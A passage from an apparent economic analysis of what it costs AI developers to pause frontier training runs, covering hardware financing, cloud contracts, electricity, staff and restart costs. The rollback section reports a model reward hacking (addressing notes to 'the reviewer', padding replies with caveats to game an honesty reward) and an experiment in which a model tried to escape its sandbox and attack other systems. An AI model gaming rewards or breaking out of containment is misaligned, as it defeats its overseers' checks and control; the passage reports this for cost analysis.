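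The level payment is one of several ways to spread the same cost. The table compares it with straight-line depreciation and with the 28% yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assumed, both with interest added. In every column, interest is 9% of the value left at the start of the year.

| Year | Straight-line plus interest | Level payment | 28% yearly loss plus interest |
|---|---|---|---|
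| 1 | $4.0 million a day | $3.5 million a day | $5.0 million a day |
| 2 | $3.7 million | $3.5 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 4 | $3.2 million | $3.5 million | $1.9 million |
| 5 | $3.0 million | $3.5 million | $1.4 million |

If chips lose 28% of their value a year, the level payment understates the cost of idling a new cluster and greatly overstates it for an old one. Frontier runs are likely to use fairly new hardware, so $3.5 million may be somewhat low for the pauses that matter most.

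The middle column describes a chip that earns the same amount, after running costs, in each of five years and nothing afterwards. After three years it is worth 45% of its price, because only two years of earnings remain. A chip's value can therefore fall a lot even when rents stay steady, as they did on the renewed H100 contracts.

The level daily payment depends more on the cluster's useful life than on the cost of capital. At a 9% cost of capital, it is $5.4 million over three years and $3.1 million over six. Over five years, it is $3.2 million at 5% and $4.1 million at 15%. If the owner could sell the cluster for $1 billion after five years, as the 28% annual loss of value implies, the five-year payment at 9% would fall to about $3.1 million.

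The reference cluster's buildings, land and utility works cost $2.5 billion, which adds about $850,000 a day to the owner's costs at 9% over 15 years. That was the longest life Microsoft used for buildings until this summer, and CFO Dive reports that the company has since extended it to 25 years. Over 25 years, depreciation alone would be 40% lower, but the level payment would fall by only 18%, to about $700,000 a day, because most of the payment is interest over such long periods.

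### How owners pay for their chips

The right value of r depends on the investor and how much risk they take. According to Patel and Nishball, hyperscalers pay the least for capital because they have other profitable businesses. Large specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave pay more, and small newcomers usually pay the most.

CoreWeave shows what a specialist pays to borrow. It uses bonds and loans secured on its chips and customer contracts. It owed about $8 billion at the start of 2025 and borrowed $8.4 billion more than it repaid during the year, so its average debt was probably around $12 billion. Its annual report shows that it paid $869 million in interest, about 7% of that average. The true rate was higher, because that figure leaves out interest that CoreWeave added to the cost of data centres under construction. One of its loans, from the investment firm Magnetar, carried 12%.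 The calculation uses 9%, which is roughly midway between 7% and 12%.

Lenders also want their money back well before a six-year life is over. CoreWeave owed $11.2 billion in June 2025 and had to repay $8.0 billion of it by the end of 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies like four- or five-year contracts with AI developers because they can then borrow for the same length of time. The customer's payments cover the loan, so neither the cloud company nor its lender has to worry much about later rental prices for the chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the capacity on to the developer, which makes the loan cheaper because the lender trusts the hyperscaler to pay.

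Hyperscalers mostly borrow on the whole company's credit. According to Mint, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta added nearly $117 billion in debt and lease liabilities in 2025 and could add close to $200 billion in 2026. Alphabet raised at least $27.5 billion in one week in February. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, said it might borrow up to $50 billion over the year.

A developer can also keep the debt out of its own accounts by using a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that raises the money, buys the equipment or the building, and leases it to the developer. Meta used one for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, and SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used one for Nvidia chips. During a pause, the developer keeps paying the lease, so H is the lease payment, as with any other rent. Some developers also promise to make up the difference if the equipment is worth less than expected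 when the lease ends, so they carry the risk of obsolescence almost as an owner would.

When a developer buys its chips with shareholders' money, r is the return the shareholders could have expected from another investment of similar risk, so r is above zero even though the developer pays no interest. For a young AI company, r could easily be 15% or more, which would put the level payment above $4 million a day.

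Alphabet's borrowing rate, by contrast, would be too low, because Google's advertising profits back its loans and a cluster on its own would not get such good terms. SemiAnalysis estimates that cloud companies with long contracts typically earn annual returns in the teens on such projects, counting debt and equity together. Those returns include the companies' profit, so they are closer to an upper limit on r than an estimate of it. A range of 9% to 15% seems fair for a cluster that has to pay for itself, and the daily cost varies by only about $600,000 across that range.

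### Whether a pause could breach a loan condition

Loans secured on chips come with conditions, and breaking one can cost far more than leaving the hardware idle, since the lender may be able to demand early repayment. CoreWeave's annual report says that under some of its loans, customer payments go first to operating expenses, fees and scheduled debt payments. CoreWeave can use the remainder for other purposes only if it is meeting its financial conditions, has not defaulted and has avoided certain performance failures specified in the loan agreement.

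If a developer pauses training on chips it rents from CoreWeave, it still owes the same rent under its take-or-pay contract, and the lender receives the same payments. The danger would be a customer that stopped paying altogether. A single customer provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so losing one contract could matter much more than a few idle weeks.

A developer that owns its cluster has to make the debt payments itself. If it had borrowed the full price of the reference cluster on the terms above, it would owe about $49 million over a two-week pause, the same as if the run had continued. Loans often require the borrower's cash flow to exceed its debt payments by some margin, but stopping a training run doesn't immediately reduce that cash flow, because the run brings in no money until the model is on sale.

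A pause that also stopped paid work would have a different effect. Suppose a cluster serves paying customers, its cash flow is normally 1.3 times its debt payments, and the lender checks this ratio every quarter. Two weeks without revenue would lower the ratio to about 1.1, and six weeks would lower it to about 0.7, too little to cover the payments. None of the 2026 pauses is known to have stopped customer service on that scale. A pause of weeks that affects only training is therefore unlikely to breach a loan condition based on this ratio, though some loan agreements may contain stricter unpublished terms, such as a deadline for bringing a new site into operation.

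## Cloud and electricity contracts that must be paid when capacity is idle

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the accelerators they use, so they pay for interest and depreciation mainly through the rent. They owe most of that rent under contracts that last five years or more, and using less capacity for a few weeks hardly changes what they pay.

### How a take-or-pay contract works

A developer and a cloud company agree on a contract's capacity, delivery schedule, price and length. The cloud company then buys the chips. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says that its contracts generally have a set length and start either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Their average length rose from four years to five during 2025.

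Customers usually owe little until the cloud provider delivers the computing capacity. CoreWeave had $66.8 billion of revenue backlog (future revenue under signed contracts) at the end of 2025, but it says that revenue is subject to delivery and availability. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue in September, more than eight years of revenue at its current rate. Much of that must be for data centres that Oracle has not finished, and a customer that pauses training today is not yet paying for those.

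Once the machines are delivered, the customer has to pay even if it does not use them. Some contracts require this by setting a minimum spend. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus on its Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the same arrangement with Amazon, to which Anthropic owes at least $110 billion by April 2036.

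A minimum spend alone would not make a short pause expensive. At $3 per accelerator-hour, two weeks of the reference cluster cost $101 million, less than 0.1% of the Amazon minimum. If Anthropic paid only for the hours it used, and Amazon checked only at the end of the ten years whether Anthropic had met the minimum, Anthropic could pause for two weeks and spend the money later.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have that freedom for capacity already delivered. In its share filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company said it pays for its long-term commitments "as compute becomes available to us" and that this capacity did not vary with demand in the period. The bill therefore depends on how many machines the supplier has delivered, which a pause doesn't change.

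Oracle told investors that for most of its large new AI contracts, customers either prepay so that it can buy the GPUs or buy the GPUs themselves and supply them. A developer that prepaid may get no new bill while the cluster is idle, but it is still using up time it has bought. A developer that supplied the GPUs bears their depreciation and cost of capital, and pays Oracle for the building, power and operations.

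A developer can rarely avoid these payments during a short pause by ending the contract. Anthropic can leave its Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. But at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe about $9 billion during the notice period and then lose the machines permanently. While computing is scarce, a developer is unlikely to give up its machines to save a few weeks' rent.

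A customer might instead transfer the capacity to another company, but cloud contracts commonly require the supplier's consent, and a two-week gap leaves little time to get it. Any income from subletting would count towards the recovered share u and would not reduce the rent.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are better documented because the company had to describe them to investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Google minimum from the amended filing of 2 November, and Tom's Hardware lists the other amounts and the terms. The capacity figures come from separate announcements and a table by the investment firm InterCapital.

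| Supplier | Amount | Term | Announced capacity | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google TPUs) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases | About 3.5 GW together with Google, 2027–2031 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | More than 1 GW by the end of 2026, plus a share of the 3.5 GW | Only on Google's uncorrected breach |
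| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Not public | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Only on Amazon's uncorrected breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Up to 1 GW | On Microsoft's uncorrected breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

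The amounts have risen quickly. The Google minimum rose from $111.1 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September to $114.5 billion in the public filing of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* gives Microsoft's share as $30 billion when the companies announced their deal in November 2025, and the minimum is now one and a half times that. The ceiling on the SpaceXAI contract rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion. Anthropic disclosed these increases in the same autumn that Amodei was calling for slower progress. The increases are compatible with that call, since customers want more of Claude than Anthropic can supply, but the company now has more rent to pay if it pauses.

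Anthropic's most recent total is $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, or $194 million a day. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

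Of the $895.4 billion total that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November, about $213.8 billion was for arrangements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The remaining amount, about $680 billion or 76%, is binding. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* attributes most of those payments to Google's chips and the rest to AMD's.

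For a pause in the next few months, the $194 million a day is more relevant than any of the larger totals, though part of it is for machines that have not yet been delivered. Anthropic's rent will rise during its delay to pretraining, from November to January, because its Microsoft minimum starts in November and the last deliveries from SpaceXAI are due in December.

### What OpenAI has promised to pay

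OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so the evidence about its contracts comes from announcements and its suppliers' accounts. The companies announced the amounts below in 2025 and early 2026.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | More than $300 billion | About five years | 4.5 GW |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion | Seven years for the first part, eight for the second | About 2 GW for the second part |
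| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | To October 2030 for the first $11.9 billion | Not public |

CoreWeave's annual report, as quoted on the anonymous web page *Wiki/Primary documents*, says OpenAI committed in March 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion. That averages nearly $6 million a day. The companies enlarged the agreement twice before the end of September.

Microsoft's accounts suggest that the $250 billion is a real obligation. In January 2026, the company said that about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. A company can count revenue this way only if it has a contract for it.

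The Oracle deal took longer to become firm because Oracle had to borrow heavily to build the sites. Oracle said in November 2026 that the financing was in place, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Its campus in Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, was nearly complete, and Oracle expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks at its next Texas campus within weeks. The 4.5 GW is in addition to the original Abilene site and is still largely planned.

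OpenAI's broader plans are much less firm. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly, but the first clearly included capacity that OpenAI was not bound to take on a fixed date. The $1.4 trillion averages $479 million a day over eight years, and OpenAI did not have to pay anything close to that during the 2026 pauses.

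A report in March 2026 said that OpenAI owned no data centres outright. Its largest deal since then is also a lease, reported in August by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI may have bought data centres elsewhere, and a tenant can own the chips inside a rented building, so treating all of OpenAI's capacity as rented is an approximation.

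### Turning a contract into a daily rent

The amount of a contract gives a daily rent if its term and capacity are also known:

daily rent per gigawatt = amount / (years × gigawatts × 365)

The Oracle contract is for $300 billion over five years and 4.5 GW, which comes to $36.5 million per gigawatt per day. At that rate, the reference cluster, with 0.209 GW of IT power, would rent for $7.6 million a day.

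The same division gives much lower figures for Anthropic's contracts.

| Contract | Rent per gigawatt per day | Rent for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | $36.5 million | $7.6 million a day |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | $18.7 million | $3.9 million a day |
| Anthropic and Amazon | $6.0 million | $1.3 million a day |

The figure of $1.3 million a day for renting 0.209 GW from Amazon is too low, because it divides a minimum payment by a maximum capacity. Anthropic will pay *at least* $110 billion for *up to* 5 GW, and it will have that much capacity for only part of the ten years. The level payment on the reference cluster's servers and networking alone is $3.5 million a day. Amazon's own Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but not by enough to explain the difference. The Microsoft figure may also be too low, because the companies' original announcement appears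 to treat the gigawatt as additional to the first $30 billion, so the minimum payment may not cover all of it.

The Oracle figure is more useful but still rough. If the 4.5 GW includes cooling and electrical losses, it should be compared with the reference cluster's peak demand of 250–290 MW, which raises the rent from $7.6 million to between $9.1 million and $10.6 million. But much of Oracle's capacity will use Vera Rubin chips, which cost more per gigawatt. Scaling the $7.6 million down by the ratio of the two construction costs, $38 billion to Foxconn's $47 billion, gives $6.2 million.

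Spot prices for Blackwell chips in early 2026, $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, provide a second estimate. Multi-year contracts are currently cheaper than short-term ones. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that its short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year commitments. A multi-year contract signed in 2026 could therefore plausibly cost about $3 per accelerator-hour, and one signed earlier may well be cheaper.

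At $3, the rent on the reference cluster is

100,000 accelerators × 24 hours × $3 = $7.2 million a day

The Oracle contract implies $3.18 per accelerator-hour before the adjustments, which is close to $3 partly by coincidence. A range of $2.50 to $4 covers most of the evidence and gives $6.0 million to $9.6 million a day. Two idle weeks would cost $84 million to $134 million in rent, with a central estimate of $101 million.

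Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about $54 million a day. If a developer has to replace idle machines this way, the short-term price is the better measure of its loss.

### Why rent is higher than the owner's cost

An owner would pay about $3.5 million a day for the reference cluster's servers and networking, $850,000 for the buildings and, at full use, roughly $400,000 for electricity. This adds up to $4.75 million a day, or about $2 per accelerator-hour. Renting the cluster would cost $7.2 million a day, 52% more.

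Risk accounts for about two fifths of the difference. The owner's calculation assumes five years of steady earnings and a 9% cost of capital, but a cloud company whose customer signs for only four years doesn't know what the chips will earn in the fifth. If it wants to recover its money within those four years, at 12%, the hardware payment rises from $3.5 million to $4.5 million a day.

The remaining $1.4 million a day has to cover repairs, spare parts, technicians, insurance, taxes and the weeks between installing machines and earning revenue from them. The rest is profit, which may be small. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income for 2025 was 13% of its revenue, and after interest it made an adjusted loss of $606 million. CoreWeave was expanding quickly, which raises costs ahead of revenue, so an established cloud company probably has a higher profit margin. Still, most of the extra rent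 seems to cover costs that the simple ownership calculation omits, so the $4.75 million is probably too low for a developer that runs its own cluster.

### Who bears the cost when developer and owner differ

Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer bears the cost of a pause. The cloud company may profit slightly, because the rent often includes electricity and an idle cluster uses less of it. If the developer pays for electricity separately, it gets that saving instead.

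The cloud company bears the cost of idle machines mainly before delivery or after the customer has left. If it finishes a building late, for example, it pays interest on chips that bring in no revenue.

Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia to pay, until April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. This would not help a developer that has paused training, because CoreWeave has already sold that capacity to the developer.

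At Google, one company owns the chips and trains the models, so it bears the whole loss itself.

### What an idle cluster still draws

An idle accelerator that is switched on still uses some power, though much less than one in training. The processors, memory, network switches and cooling pumps around it also keep running. Operators often leave machines on so they can find faults and restart quickly.

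Suppose the reference cluster's whole facility draws an average of 220 MW during training, about four fifths of its peak demand, and 30% of that average, or 66 MW, when the machines are on but idle. The true idle share depends on how many components the operator puts to sleep.

At $50 per megawatt-hour, the energy for a day of training costs

220 MW × 24 hours × $50 = $264,000

and the energy for an idle day costs $79,000. An idle day therefore saves $185,000 of energy. Switching everything off would save nearly all of the $264,000, at the price of a slower restart and some wear.

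A large customer's electricity bill consists mainly of an energy charge and a demand charge. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest power draw during the month, or on the amount of power it has reserved. Utilities charge for demand because they have to build lines and substations for the peak, and the cost of these doesn't fall when the customer uses less. At $15 per kilowatt a month, a plausible American rate, a 270 MW peak costs about $4.05 million a month, or $133,000 a day.

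A two-week pause usually leaves the demand charge unchanged, because the cluster still reaches its peak power draw during the same month.

| | Training | Idle but switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $264,000 | $79,000 | Close to zero |
| Demand charge | $133,000 | $133,000 | $133,000 |
| Total | $397,000 | $212,000 | $133,000 |
| Saving compared with training | | $185,000 | Up to $264,000 |

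### Minimum bills for data centres

A pause that lasted a whole billing month could also reduce the demand charge. If the highest draw that month were 66 MW, the charge would fall from $4.05 million to about $1 million. Some utilities now prevent such reductions for new data centres because they fear building lines that customers never use and leaving households to pay for them.

AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, has one of the best-known tariffs that charge data centres for unused capacity. The state regulator approved it in July 2025 for new data centres larger than 25 MW. Customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have signed up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a period of gradual build-up. The minimum applies to network charges, and customers in Ohio can buy the energy itself from other suppliers.

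Under an 85% minimum, the reference cluster's demand charge could not fall below $3.44 million a month. A month-long pause would reduce the charge by about $600,000 instead of $3 million. The difference is about $80,000 a day, roughly 1% of the rent, so even a strict tariff makes little difference to the cost of a pause, though it matters much more to a company that abandons a site.

Developers have taken on other electricity costs that continue during a pause. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. In June, federal regulators ordered the six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, which may lead to more such charges. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic agreed in September to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters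 could not confirm this. A developer with an idle cluster would save on fuel for such generators but would still owe the payments on the generators themselves.

An operator that has bought power ahead at a fixed price may be able to resell any it doesn't need, at a profit if that day's market price is above the contract price and at a loss if it is below.

### How much electricity changes the cost of a pause

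The $185,000 saved each day is only 2.6% of the $7.2 million daily rent, and adds up to $2.6 million over two weeks. The developer gets this saving only if it pays for electricity separately.

The saving is also temporary, because the run will use the same energy later. Meanwhile, a developer that pays for its own electricity spends $212,000 per idle day on idle power and the demand charge, which it would not have spent if the run had finished on time. This daily cost is E in the cost formula. A two-week pause therefore adds about $3 million to the electricity bill for the finished model.

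Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2% to 6% of the total cost of developing the four models they studied most closely. For the reference cluster, electricity at full use is about 10% of the combined cost of hardware and electricity. If research staff still account for 29% to 49% of the total cost, as they did for those four models, electricity's share would be roughly 5% to 7%, somewhat higher than for most of the older models.

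## Idle staff, lost progress and the cost of restarting

How a developer handles a pause has little effect on the cluster's rent, but it strongly affects the other two terms in the cost formula, the pay of idle staff (iW) and the one-off cost of stopping and restarting (Q).

### What the staff cost

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is $18.6 million a day. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of the quarter, so the average employee cost about $3,500 a day, or $1.3 million a year. Shares made up about $1.1 billion of the quarter's total.

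Even this leaves out restricted stock units, a large part of what Anthropic's staff earn. These are promises of shares that most recipients earn over four years. They pay out only if the company goes public, so it had booked no expense for them by June. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $2.9 billion would be booked at once if the IPO had closed that month, with $23.7 billion to follow over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly over that period, the $23.7 billion comes to $31 million a day, which is more than the daily total of all personnel costs in the accounts.

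The OpenAI figures are older and less reliable. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives a headcount of 4,000. Quartz traces the $1.5 million average to 2025 projections that OpenAI showed investors. The company has since grown, and Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, reports its hiring plan for 2026. No newer pay figure seems to be public. The OpenAI rows below use Anthropic's cash cost of about $460,000 per person a year, and the last row assumes that OpenAI reached 8,000 people with the same average pay.

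| Whole company | Staff cost per day |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, cash only | $6.6 million |
| Anthropic, as booked | $18.6 million |
| Anthropic, with the unbooked shares | About $50 million |
| OpenAI, 4,000 staff | About $21 million |
| OpenAI, 8,000 staff | About $43 million |

Several of these totals exceed the $7.2 million daily rent on the reference cluster. But they cover salespeople, lawyers and product engineers as well as researchers, and most of them keep working as usual when one training run stops.

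### The team behind one run

For their 2024 estimate that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work that went into each model. They estimated how much of their working time the contributors listed on each model's research paper had spent on it. For three of the four models, they assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job per contributor, with a median of 20%. They multiplied this by the length of development and by yearly pay, with a median of $330,000 including company shares, taxes and benefits. They left out data centre workers. Without company shares, staff made up 19% to 33% of the cost.

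Both compute and staff costs have grown since. A 90-day run on the reference cluster would cost an owner about $430 million, roughly eleven times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run. Pay per person has risen to roughly four to six times their median, so staff would make up the same share of the cost only if the team had also become two or three times as large.

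Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's computing and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter, so booked personnel costs were 15% of that expense and personnel costs combined. Including the unbooked shares would raise the staff share to a little under a third, which is within the 2024 range. Neither figure is closely comparable with that range, because both cover all of Anthropic's staff and the computing that serves customers. The staff share has probably fallen since 2024, but not as far as 15%.

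Nobody has published the size of the team on a current frontier run. If staff still made up 29% to 49% of the cost of the reference cluster's run, W would be $2.9 million to $6.9 million a day. At $2 million per person a year, that would pay for roughly 540 to 1,260 people working full-time on the run, which seems too many for a company of 5,300. A team of 250 is a more plausible guess and would cost $1.4 million a day, or 16% of the total for staff and rent. Teams of 100 and 500 would cost $0.5 million and $2.7 million a day.

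### Whether anyone is idle

The best-documented case of a developer moving staff for safety reasons is Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers, which began well before the security incidents of July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start to early April, when the security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

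At the average booked cost, 150 engineers come to about $525,000 a day, or $37 million over ten weeks. None of that was pay for idle time, but Anthropic gave up the features those engineers would have built. The formula excludes the resulting loss of later revenue.

Reassigning staff suits long pauses better than short ones, because people lose some time adjusting to unfamiliar work. If an engineer works at half speed for the first two weeks in a new job, the lost time wastes a tenth of their pay over a ten-week pause but half of it over a two-week pause.

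In a short pause, the training run's own team is usually busy finding out what went wrong, testing the saved checkpoints and fixing the cause. Researchers are more likely to run out of work if they also lose their AI tools or the computing they need for experiments. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, so a ban on using the newest models internally would slow down even the engineers who had moved to other work.

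If a 250-person team wastes a quarter of its time, iW is about $350,000 a day, or $4.9 million over two weeks, which is 5% of the rent. It could be as low as $50,000 a day for a small team with little idle time, and would be nearly $1.4 million a day for a team of 500 that wastes half its time.

### What a stop loses

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. In common number formats, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with two trillion parameters, that is about 28 terabytes, which would take just under five minutes to write to storage at 100 gigabytes a second. Training can continue during the write if the machines first copy the checkpoint to spare memory.

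The reference cluster rents for $300,000 an hour, or $5,000 a minute. In a planned stop, the operator saves a checkpoint before halting, so the run loses a few minutes at most. An unplanned stop loses all progress since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. With hourly checkpoints, the average loss is 30 minutes, or $150,000.

Large training runs often stop unexpectedly because one broken part can halt thousands of accelerators that work in step. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models has one of the fullest public records of these stops. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which only 47 were planned. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average loss per interruption was less than about 17 minutes.

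SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* is more recent, but it is a model with adjustable settings, not a measurement. For a cluster of 5,184 GPUs at a good cloud provider, it assumes a failure every 4.8 hours and estimates that downtime takes 12.9% of the cluster's time, or about 37 minutes per failure. At a weaker provider, the loss rises to 27.7%. The loss depends heavily on whether a spare machine is ready, because without one the job waits for a repair that typically takes hours or days. Experienced providers told SemiAnalysis that they keep 2% to 6% of their machines in reserve.

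Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Meta's record works out at one unplanned interruption per 51,000 accelerator-hours, and SemiAnalysis' assumption at one failure per 25,000. At those rates, 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 15 to 30 minutes. A run of that size has to save its state very often, and there is a simple way to work out how often. If each checkpoint holds up training for a time d, the interval between checkpoints is t, and failures come on average every M minutes, the fraction of time lost is

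d/t + t/(2M)

Here d/t is the time spent saving, and t/(2M) is the work lost to failures. The sum is smallest when

t = √(2dM)

With d at 10 seconds and M at 30 minutes, the best interval is about 3.2 minutes. An unplanned stop would then lose 1.6 minutes of work on average, worth about $8,000, and would cost almost the same as a planned stop. This calculation assumes that every failure halts the whole run. Developers of the largest runs have a strong incentive to keep the healthy machines running after a failure, although SemiAnalysis says this is less well understood in training than in inference.

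Stopping an RL run can waste more. A model in RL may spend hours on one task, and a halt throws away unfinished attempts unless the software can save the partial work and the state of the machine it was using. If attempts last four hours and three quarters of the cluster is generating them, a sudden stop loses an average of two hours of work on those machines, or $450,000. An operator could let the attempts finish before routine maintenance, but often can't wait in a safety pause, because those attempts may be what prompted the pause.

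### Going back to an older checkpoint

A stopped run can normally resume from its newest checkpoint. In a rollback, the developer deliberately returns to an older one and discards the training done since then.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview after its researchers noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks to keep it from learning them again.

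The size of that run is not public. Three days on the reference cluster would cost $21.6 million in rent, or $18 million to $29 million across the range of rents. An owner would lose about $14 million. That figure includes the full power bill because repeating the training after a rollback uses the same electricity again.

The cost depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If Anthropic had taken ten days to spot the problem, the same calculation would put the cost at $72 million. It had been slower with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and did not detect that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

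A later experiment suggests why Anthropic thought it was worth losing three days. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments (sets of tasks with their tools and scoring rules) that models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its isolated workspace and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. These environments made up a far larger share of the training than they would in a normal run, so the experiment doesn't show what three more days would have done to Mythos Preview.

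A rollback belongs in Q only when it is part of the pause, because a developer can roll back a run and restart it the same day, or pause for weeks without discarding any progress.

### Restarting after a safety pause

An operator can restart a run after a hardware failure by replacing the faulty part, but after a safety pause the developer may first have to change what the run trains on and check it again.

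Anthropic's work in April shows how much checking this can involve. The company had been producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, and it found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze, staff tested and repaired the environments they owned. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. Anthropic does not describe the freeze as a halt to training. Some environments also had to wait for a manual review after the company's summer pause.

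Anthropic has not published the number of environments or the hours the work took, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a run uses 5,000 environments, and the staff who review and fix them are each paid $2 million a year, or $8,700 per working day. A half-hour review of every environment would cost $2.7 million. If 10% were faulty and each took a day to fix, repairs would add $4.4 million. The repairs arguably aren't a cost of the pause, since a developer would want to fix a broken environment anyway. Reviewing the sound environments again is more clearly a cost of the pause.

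The paused run may also have lost its place in the schedule. Where all of a company's workloads share the same computing capacity, as they do at Anthropic, other jobs will probably have taken over the accelerators. While those jobs run, the machines are doing useful work and add nothing to the idle-capital cost. But accelerators whose jobs finish early sit idle until the last job ends. If the jobs end evenly over two days, each accelerator is idle for an average of one day, at a total cost of $7.2 million. The developer can avoid most of this cost by saving checkpoints of the other jobs and stopping them together.

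### A range for Q

Machines that have stayed on and in use may need only an hour or two before a run can restart. After weeks of idleness, testing the hardware and getting 100,000 accelerators working together again could plausibly take between four hours and a day. The table prices each part at the reference cluster's rent, and the staff work at the pay assumed above.

| Part of Q | Stop of a few hours | Pause of several weeks | Same pause with a three-day rollback |
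|---|---|---|---|
| Work lost since the last checkpoint | Up to $0.5 million | Up to $0.5 million | Up to $0.5 million |
| Restarting and testing machines | $0.3–0.6 million | $1.2–7.2 million | $1.2–7.2 million |
| Reviewing and repairing environments | None | Up to $7.1 million | Up to $7.1 million |
| Waiting for other jobs to finish | None | Up to $7.2 million | Up to $7.2 million |
| Repeating discarded training | None | None | $18–29 million |
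| Total | $0.3–1.1 million | $1–22 million | $19–51 million |

A reasonable central estimate for a pause of several weeks without a rollback is $10 million, equal to about a day and a half of rent. A developer that resumed too early and had to stop again would pay most of that a second time, so it has some financial reason to finish the safety review before restarting.

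## Other work a paused cluster can do

The recovered share of the rent, u, can change the cost of a pause more than any price in the formula. The reference cluster's rent could plausibly be between $6.0 million and $9.6 million a day, a factor of 1.6. Raising u from 0 to 0.9 cuts the unrecovered part of a $7.2 million daily rent to $720,000, a factor of 10. The developer can also influence u during the pause, whereas its contracts fixed the rent long before.

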